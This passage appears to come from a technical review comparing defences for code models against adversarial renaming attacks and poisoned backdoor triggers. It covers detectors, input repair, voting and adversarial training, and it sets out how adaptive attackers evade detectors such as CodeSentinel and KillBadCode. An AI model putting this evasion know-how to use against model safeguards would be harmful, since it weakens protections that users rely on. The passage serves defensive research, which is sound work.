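| Beam-Attack | Clone detection | 90.16% | 98.48% | 84.6% |
| Beam-Attack | Vulnerability detection | 89.16% | 93.75% | 80.6% |
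| Beam-Attack | Code summarisation | 76.58% | 87.89% | 50.4% |

Repair alone beats fine-tuning in all six rows, but detection followed by repair does worse than fine-tuning in four of them. Against MHM and WIR-Random, which choose stranger names, detection followed by repair still beats fine-tuning in all three tasks, though by only 0.2 points for WIR-Random in vulnerability detection. The products are rough because they assume that repair works equally well on flagged and unflagged programs, but they suggest that EP-Shield's lead over fine-tuning could disappear against attacks that pick plausible names.

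A team could avoid the problem by repairing every program, flagged or not. But a model with 7 billion parameters would then have to rewrite all incoming code, and the effect on the answers for clean programs is unknown.

### Voting against adversarial training

ENBECOME, the voting defence, also needs no detector. Han and colleagues tested it against two methods of adversarial training: RoPGen, which trains on code rewritten in other styles, and SPACE, which alters the numerical representations of names. The victim model was CodeBERT, and the attacks were MHM, ALERT and CODA. Here a lower attack success rate is better:

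| Task | Defence | Clean accuracy | Average attack success rate | Estimated accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | None | 61.86% | 42.43% | 36% |
| Defect detection | SPACE | 64.23% | 27.29% | 47% |
| Defect detection | RoPGen | 63.40% | 21.77% | 50% |
| Defect detection | ENBECOME | 62.15% | 9.74% | 56% |
| Clone detection | None | 96.72% | 21.51% | 76% |
| Clone detection | SPACE | 97.05% | 12.47% | 85% |
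| Clone detection | RoPGen | 97.30% | 5.54% | 92% |
| Clone detection | ENBECOME | 96.72% | 1.33% | 95% |

ENBECOME had the lowest attack success rate for every attack on both tasks. The 5.54% for RoPGen is the mean of its three published clone detection results (2.19%, 3.92% and 10.51%). Han and colleagues give the average as 3.52%, which is too low and makes RoPGen look more effective than it was.

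The last column is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. This assumes that the attack success rate covers only programs the model answered correctly before the attack. The published formula includes all altered programs, but taken literally, that would mean ENBECOME is right on 90% of attacked programs in defect detection and only 62% of clean ones.

On defect detection, ENBECOME's attack success rate is less than half of RoPGen's, but its accuracy under attack is only about 6 points higher (56% compared with 50%), and guessing would get about half right. A low attack success rate is poor evidence of protection when the victim model is this weak. A model that called every function defective would be useless, but its attack success rate would be zero because no edit could change its answer. Clone detection is the better test because CodeBERT performs well on it, and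 there ENBECOME leads RoPGen by between 3 and 4 points of accuracy.

SPACE may not be a strong example of adversarial training either, since it did far worse than MARVEL in tests by Wang and colleagues. Han and colleagues did not test MARVEL.

### Training once or paying for every input

Adversarial training takes a lot of time once, while a voting defence takes a little extra time for each program. Han and colleagues emphasise how much preparation time ENBECOME saves compared with RoPGen, almost 39 hours in defect detection and 95 hours in clone detection. But the preparation time they list for ENBECOME was spent making altered copies of 1,000 test programs. The next 1,000 programs would need their own copies, so this time should be counted as running time.

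Let T be the training time of the adversarially trained model, *a* the seconds it then needs per program and *r* the seconds the reactive defence needs per program. The reactive defence has used up its head start after

$$N=\frac{T}{r-a}$$

programs. In defect detection, ENBECOME takes 1.328 seconds to prepare the copies of a program and 0.724 seconds to run CodeBERT on them, or 2.052 seconds in all. RoPGen takes 141,010 seconds to train and 0.010 seconds per program, so N = 141,010 / 2.042, or about 69,000. The last column of the table leaves out the preparation time, in case a team can prepare copies on spare processors:

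| Task | ENBECOME compared with | Training time | Break-even | Break-even, model runs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | SPACE | 37 minutes | 1,100 programs | 3,200 programs |
| Defect detection | RoPGen | 39 hours | 69,000 programs | 197,000 programs |
| Clone detection | SPACE | 2.9 hours | 3,600 programs | 6,800 programs |
| Clone detection | RoPGen | 95 hours | 119,000 programs | 225,000 programs |

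A team that checks 10,000 programs a day for defects would pass the break-even point with SPACE in less than three hours and with RoPGen in a week. After that, the adversarially trained model uses less compute overall until a new attack forces the team to retrain, which restarts the count. A small team that checks a few hundred programs a day and expects to retrain every few months might never reach RoPGen's break-even point of 69,000 programs.

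Voting only on flagged programs takes much less time. If a leave-one-out detector takes 0.05 seconds per program, as estimated earlier for defect detection, and flags 5% of programs, the extra time falls from about 2 seconds per program to 0.15. The break-even point then rises to about 15,000 programs for SPACE and 920,000 for RoPGen.

These figures cover computing time only and leave out the work of maintaining the training pipeline.

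### Normalisation plus retraining

CoDefense combines normalisation with retraining, so it belongs partly to each side. Tian and colleagues compared it with adversarial training across 27 combinations of three models, three tasks and three attacks. They report that CoDefense was more effective and improved time efficiency by 85.86%. If that figure means a reduction in time, CoDefense takes about a seventh as long as adversarial training. Most of the saving probably arises because normalising a program requires no search for damaging edits.

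The attacks suit the question fairly well because they include both renaming and restructuring. Tian and colleagues left out attacks that need access to the model's internals, reasoning that these transfer poorly to other models and tasks.

*UNICODE* (2025) describes a similar hybrid defence against renaming attacks. It replaces all names with placeholders, uses a large language model to generate meaningful new ones, and fine-tunes the victim model on the renamed code. The paper compares UniCode with both kinds of defence, including CodeDenoise, which repairs inputs, and MARVEL. UniCode gave the best protection in 82.22% of the cases tested, with average improvements of 9.86% to 46.1% over the other defences. These summary figures don't rank CodeDenoise against MARVEL.

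Both hybrids retrain the model on standardised code rather than on code generated by an attack. Their results therefore count against adversarial training more than against retraining in general.

### Stored attacks and fresh ones

Most of these experiments reuse edits found by attacking the undefended model and don't search for new ones that mislead the defended model. In the main EP-Shield test, all the adversarial programs come from attacks on the original victim models. Tian and colleagues also test the adversarially trained models on stored files, according to the instructions published with their code. Han and colleagues define attack success over a set of altered test programs and don't describe a new search against each defence.

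Testing on stored attacks makes nearly any defence look good, because the attacker found each edit by trial and error on one particular set of weights, and a small change to the weights or the names in the code may be enough to make the attack fail. When Wang and colleagues ran new attacks on their retrained models, the MHM attack misled CodeBERT in defect detection almost as often as before retraining.

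A simple control would help separate real protection from this effect. Engineers could retrain the victim model on clean code only, from a different random starting point, and test it on the stored programs. Adversarial training isn't needed to explain any right answers that this model recovers. The matching control for repair would be renaming the identifiers at random. Without such controls, it is hard to tell whether stored attacks favour repair or retraining more.

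### Using both defences together

Gonçalves (2025), in *Robustness of AI Models in Software Vulnerability Detection*, combined adversarial fine-tuning with a normaliser that replaces every function and variable name with a placeholder such as `VAR0`. The model under attack was a 1.23-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2 that had already learned to find flaws in C and C++ functions with placeholder names. The altered programs used to attack it contained dead code, swapped comparisons, rewritten loops and partly replaced names.

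| Model | Test programs | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Clean | 66% | 66% |
| Original | Altered | 60% | 59% |
| Adversarially fine-tuned | Altered | 65% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned, with normaliser | Names fully replaced | 64% | 63% |

Adversarial fine-tuning recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, and accuracy was slightly lower when the normaliser was added. The test set had about 1,000 programs, so the last two rows differ by about ten correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. Gonçalves did not test the normaliser without adversarial fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show which of the two contributes more.

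The altered programs also contained no names chosen to mislead the model, which are what the normaliser is meant to remove. Gonçalves applied the same fixed edits to every program, without searching for damaging ones, and replaced names only with neutral placeholders. The normaliser might have helped much more against a renaming attack such as ALERT.

None of these experiments put a detector in front of an adversarially trained model. In summarisation with CodeBERT, adversarial fine-tuning failed on 25.26% of adversarial programs and EP-Shield's repair failed on 8.92% of them. If these failures were independent, both defences would fail on only about 2.3%. But a program that defeats one defence is probably more likely than average to defeat the other. Detectors that measure the victim model's reactions would also need new thresholds, because a model trained to rely less on names should react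 less when a name is removed. Weaker reactions might reduce false alarms on clean code, but they might also make the remaining attacks harder to detect.

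## Does detection hold up against an attacker who knows about it?

Most detectors for image models failed once an attacker knew about them. Researchers have rarely tested this on code models. In the most relevant test, the detector lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

### Stored attacks and adaptive attackers

In a stored test of a detector, researchers count how many previously saved adversarial programs it flags. An adaptive attacker knows of the detector and designs the attack with it in mind. If g(x′) is the suspicion score of an edited program and τ is the threshold for raising a flag, this attacker needs a program that meets two conditions at once:

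$$f(x')\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad g(x')<\tau,\qquad x'\in S(x)$$

As before, f is the victim model, y is the correct answer, and S(x) is the set of programs reachable from x through semantics-preserving changes.

A test on stored programs measures how often the detector catches programs that mislead the model. It doesn't measure how hard it is to find a program that both misleads the model and gets past the detector. Suppose a detector flags 90% of the edited programs that mislead the model. An attacker who finds 20 such versions of one program, each with an independent 10% chance of passing, would get at least one past the detector 88% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower because versions of the same program resemble one another. But an attacker who understands the detector can deliberately look for edits that it misses.

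*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence has been completely specified. If the defenders later change the defence, they need to test it again. The paper also recommends judging each input by whichever attack works best against it. If two attacks each mislead a model on 20% of programs, and no program is misclassified under both, the model withstands both attacks on only 60% of programs.

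### What happened to detectors for images

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know a detector was in place. The second knew everything about it, including its weights. The third knew the detector's type and how it was trained, but not its weights or the exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, even against the first attacker. The second attacker evaded all ten. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

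One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. An attacker who knew about it succeeded every time, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average. Carlini and Wagner found that detectors built from a second neural network were the least effective group. That is a bad sign for CodeGarrison and EP-Shield, which both use neural networks to judge another network's input.

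The most effective detector switched off random parts of the model and checked whether the answer stayed the same. To evade it on small photographs, the attacker had to make changes about five times as large, though people still couldn't see them. The detector still caught 60% of the images altered by the first adaptive attack, but a redesigned attack succeeded 98% of the time. A detector that withstands one adaptive attack may therefore still fail against a better one.

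Over the next few years, developers tested their defences more thoroughly, but the defences didn't hold up much better. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, several of them detectors. Developers had already run adaptive attacks on almost all thirteen, but Tramèr and colleagues still got past every one. Twelve of the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

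Many of the original tests reused an attack built for a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend designing a new attack for each defence, keeping it simple and aiming it at the whole system. They conclude that this work can't be automated, so a standard set of attacks can't replace it.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection is closer in difficulty to robust classification than it looks, at least if computing time doesn't matter. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without working out the right answer.

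Treat the victim model and its detector as one system that either answers or rejects each input. The system is robust on a program x at distance d if it answers x correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly answers every version of x within distance d. From this system, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives an answer:

1. Run the system on the incoming program x̂. If the system accepts it, return the system's answer.
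2. If the system rejects x̂, search all the versions within distance d/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the answer for that version. If there is none, guess.

This classifier is robust at distance d/2. To see why, suppose an attacker changes x into an input x̂ at most d/2 away.

- If the system accepts x̂, its answer is right, because x̂ is within distance d of x.
- If the system rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself is within d/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x.
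- The search may find some other version x′ before it reaches x. By the triangle inequality, which holds that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

$$\operatorname{dist}(x,x')\le \operatorname{dist}(x,\hat{x})+\operatorname{dist}(\hat{x},x')\le \tfrac{d}{2}+\tfrac{d}{2}=d$$

So x′ is also within distance d of x. Within that distance, the system accepts only versions of x that it answers correctly. It accepted x′, so the classifier's answer is right.

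Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at distance d/2 yields a detector robust at distance d. The detector rejects a program if the classifier would give a different answer for any version within d/2 of it.

### Measuring distance in renamed identifiers

The first proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. One such distance for code is the number of identifiers whose names differ between two versions of a program. If an identifier has different names in x and x′, its name in x̂ must differ from at least one of those names, so the distance from x to x′ can't exceed the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′.

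Suppose a detector is robust to any two renamings, and it rejects the earlier C function in which an attacker renamed `size` to `mp3`. The classifier then tries the versions that differ from the altered function by one name, including the original. Any version the detector accepts is at most two renamings from the original, so the classifier's answer for that version is right.

The table shows how much searching this could take for a program with seven identifiers and a vocabulary of 5,000 names. It assumes that checking a version takes one CodeBERT pass, at the speed that Han and colleagues measured in defect detection:

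| Renamings the detector withstands | Renamings the classifier withstands | Versions to search | Longest search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 35,000 | 4 minutes |
| 4 | 2 | 525 million | 44 days |
| 6 | 3 | 4.4 trillion | 1,000 years |
| 7 (all of them) | 7 (all of them) | 8 × 10²⁵ | 18 quadrillion years |

In the last row, the classifier withstands as many renamings as the detector because two versions of this program differ by at most seven names, so any version the search finds is within the range the detector covers. This matters because an attacker can often rename as many identifiers as necessary. A detector that stopped every renaming attack could be used to build a classifier that resisted them all, even if it ran slowly.

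The search can stop at the first accepted version, so it may finish much sooner. CodeImprove's repair step similarly edits a flagged program until the detector accepts the result.

The converse also carries over, with one exception. A classifier that withstands one renaming can be turned into a detector that withstands two, unless the two renamings swap a pair of names, because undoing only one of them would give two variables the same name. A valid certificate for ENBECOME's voting defence would therefore yield a detector, but the published proof has gaps.

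### Is detection really easier?

Tramèr used the result to check published claims. If a detector's developers report high robustness at distance d, they imply that an equally robust classifier exists at d/2. Of the 14 image detectors he examined, 12 implied a classifier much more robust than the best one known. One detector's results implied 75% accuracy against attacks of a size at which the best classifier reached only 30%. That detector was probably weaker than it seemed, rather than an unrecognized breakthrough, because most of the 14 teams had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks.

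The construction doesn't turn a fast detector into a fast classifier, so detection may still be easier in practice. Tramèr doubts that unlimited computing power at the time of use would make classifiers much more robust, since the evidence suggests that they are limited by a shortage of training data, and the construction needs no extra data. This argument is based on experience and is not part of the proof.

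The factor of two is also a real advantage. On small photographs, the best classifier with a mathematical guarantee was right on 39% of images for changes of up to 4/255 of a pixel's range, while the best detector with a guarantee reached 37% for changes twice as large. For a program with seven identifiers, withstanding six renamings instead of three could decide whether an attack works.

This check is less useful for code, because it relies on a comparison with reliable results for robust classifiers. Tramèr estimates a detector's robust accuracy by subtracting its missed attacks, its false alarms and the victim model's ordinary errors from 100%. If CodeGarrison protected a model that was right on 96.7% of clean programs, its published rates for the ALERT attack would give a robust accuracy of 100 − 3.2 − 6.5 − 3.3 = 87%. CodeBERT trained with RoPGen reaches an estimated 92% in clone detection,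 so CodeGarrison's rates don't imply a breakthrough. But neither figure seems to come from tests with attackers who adapted to the defence, so both may be too high.

### The few adaptive tests on code

Cheng and colleagues tested CodeSentinel, their three-layer detector, against attackers who knew its design. Its score was 0.82 without adaptation and 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62 under three adaptive attacks. The paper labels these scores AUC in the table's caption and F1 in the text, but 0.82 matches the AUC it gives elsewhere.

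In the worst case, adapted attacks lowered CodeSentinel's detection score from 0.82 to 0.62. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it "does not collapse", which is generous if the scores are AUCs, because random guessing would get 0.5. An AUC of 0.62 means that a planted part of the code gets a higher score than a harmless part only 62% of the time. The most damaging attack targeted the third layer's leave-one-out test, so this is the closest thing to an adaptive test of leave-one-out detection on code. The results cover only detection, so the adapted attacks may also have become worse at misleading the victim model.

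In another experiment, the attacks targeted DePA, which looks for lines that are hard to predict. DePA's F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.23. The same attacks lowered CodeSentinel's F1 from 0.81 to 0.72, even though they didn't target it.

KillBadCode did much better against two adaptive attacks that tried to make backdoor triggers look more natural. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* reports that it still detected 96.48% and 94.93% of the poisoned examples on average, with false positive rates of 5.40% and 7.05%. However, the attacks used CodeBERT to measure naturalness, while KillBadCode uses a 4-gram model, and the two models differ in which tokens they score as unusual. When Yuan and colleagues tampered with the detector's reference code instead, its detection rate fell almost to zero. KillBadCode also searches whole training sets for repeated tokens, so none of these results applies directly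 to a detector that checks one program at a time.

In *Statement-level Adversarial Attack on Vulnerability Detection Models via Out-Of-Distribution Features*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2025) present SLODA, an attack that changes whole statements. They report that across 12 models it was more effective, more efficient and harder to detect than four earlier attacks. This comparison doesn't establish how often a particular detector would catch SLODA, but it does suggest that detection rates measured on older attacks will be too optimistic for newer ones.

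The other main detectors seem to have no adaptive test on code:

| Detector | What it relies on | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| OSEQL, CodePurify | Leave-one-out scores | Backdoor triggers |
| WDR | Leave-one-out scores | Four stored attacks on English text |
| Outlier rule of Yefet and colleagues | Names that don't fit together | Attackers unaware of the rule |
| EP-Shield | Naturalness, distilled from GPT-4 | Clean code, and repair of stored attacks |
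| CodeGarrison | A trained classifier | Stored attacks of a type left out of training |
| CodeImprove | Disagreement between layers | Ordinary mistakes by the victim model |

*Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* tested CodeGarrison on attacks left out of its training, using 3,000 altered and 3,000 clean programs for each attack. This comes closest to testing a detector against a new attack, but the altered programs came from attacks on other models, and none had to evade CodeGarrison.

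Mu and colleagues suggest that future renaming attacks could use EP-Shield's naturalness score as a constraint. Such an attack would be a proper adaptive test, but their experiments don't include one. *Semantics-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) proposes measuring EP-Shield's benefit across several kinds of edit, which would at least show how well it works against changes other than renaming.

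### What a detector still costs the attacker

A detector may still be useful even if an attacker who knows about it can evade it. If the victim model's weights and answers stay the same, any edited program that passes the detector and misleads the model would also have misled the model without the detector. Adding a detector therefore can't create new successful attacks, although it can raise false alarms. Adversarial training changes the weights, so it may introduce weaknesses that the original model lacked.

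A detector can also rule out the attacker's most effective edits. In vulnerability detection, Mu and colleagues found that MHM misled CodeBERT 41.94% of the time, while ALERT, which uses more plausible names, did so only 1.67% of the time. If a naturalness detector forced attackers to switch from MHM to ALERT, it would therefore prevent most of the successful attacks, even if it caught none of ALERT's. But newer attacks weaken this argument. Strike almost always succeeds against CodeBERT on Juliet, and human evaluators in Duan and colleagues' study generally found its edits natural.

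There is direct evidence that blending in weakens backdoor triggers. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* tried the common word `get` as a trigger, which occurs in 61.48% of the functions in one Python dataset. It looked natural but was weak, because it already appeared in the training data with many different answers.

Detection also makes it harder to search for an adversarial program that works. Even if each of the 2,000 or so queries in an ALERT attack looked no more suspicious than clean code, a detector with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 20 of them, and a reviewer would probably notice that they were near-copies of one program. An attacker can avoid this by searching on a similar model and sending only the finished program to the target model, although the program may then fail there.

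Keeping the detector secret doesn't help much. Carlini and Wagner tested an attacker who had no access to the real detector's weights and practised on a substitute. Against the most effective detector, 90% of the altered images of digits that worked on the substitute also worked on the real system. Slightly larger changes raised this to 98%. Secrecy might protect a commercial service better if attackers don't know what type of detector it uses, but they may be able to work that out from which inputs it rejects.

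Replacing a detector is easier than retraining the model it protects. A team could change detectors whenever attackers learned to evade the current one, or run several and vary which one checks each program. Each new detector would still need to be tested against attackers who know about it.

### Adversarial training under the same test

Attackers can also adapt to adversarial training, by searching for edits that mislead the retrained model. But for images, adversarial training has a better record than detection. Tramèr says it is the only defence to have held up over time among those without a mathematical guarantee. This is probably because the full method attacks the model's current weights in every round, so the model trains against an attacker who keeps adapting.

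Many versions of adversarial training for code, including Yin and colleagues', attack the model only once. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned models on programs edited by Strike and found that the models also did better against other attacks, without getting worse on clean code. But they tested the models on fixed sets of edited programs, so the result has the same weakness as a detector's score on stored attacks. The few tests that ran new attacks, on MARVEL and on Sun and colleagues' Llama model, gave mixed results.

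Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. They attribute this to weak attacks during training, since a model trained on few successful attacks doesn't learn to resist them. Training a code model together with a detector could cause the same problem.

No published study of code models seems to have compared detection and adversarial training fairly. A fair comparison would give attackers full knowledge of each defence and the same number of queries against it. It would count an attack as successful only if the victim model gave a wrong answer and no detector flagged the program, and it would judge both defences by the same standard for false alarms and clean accuracy.
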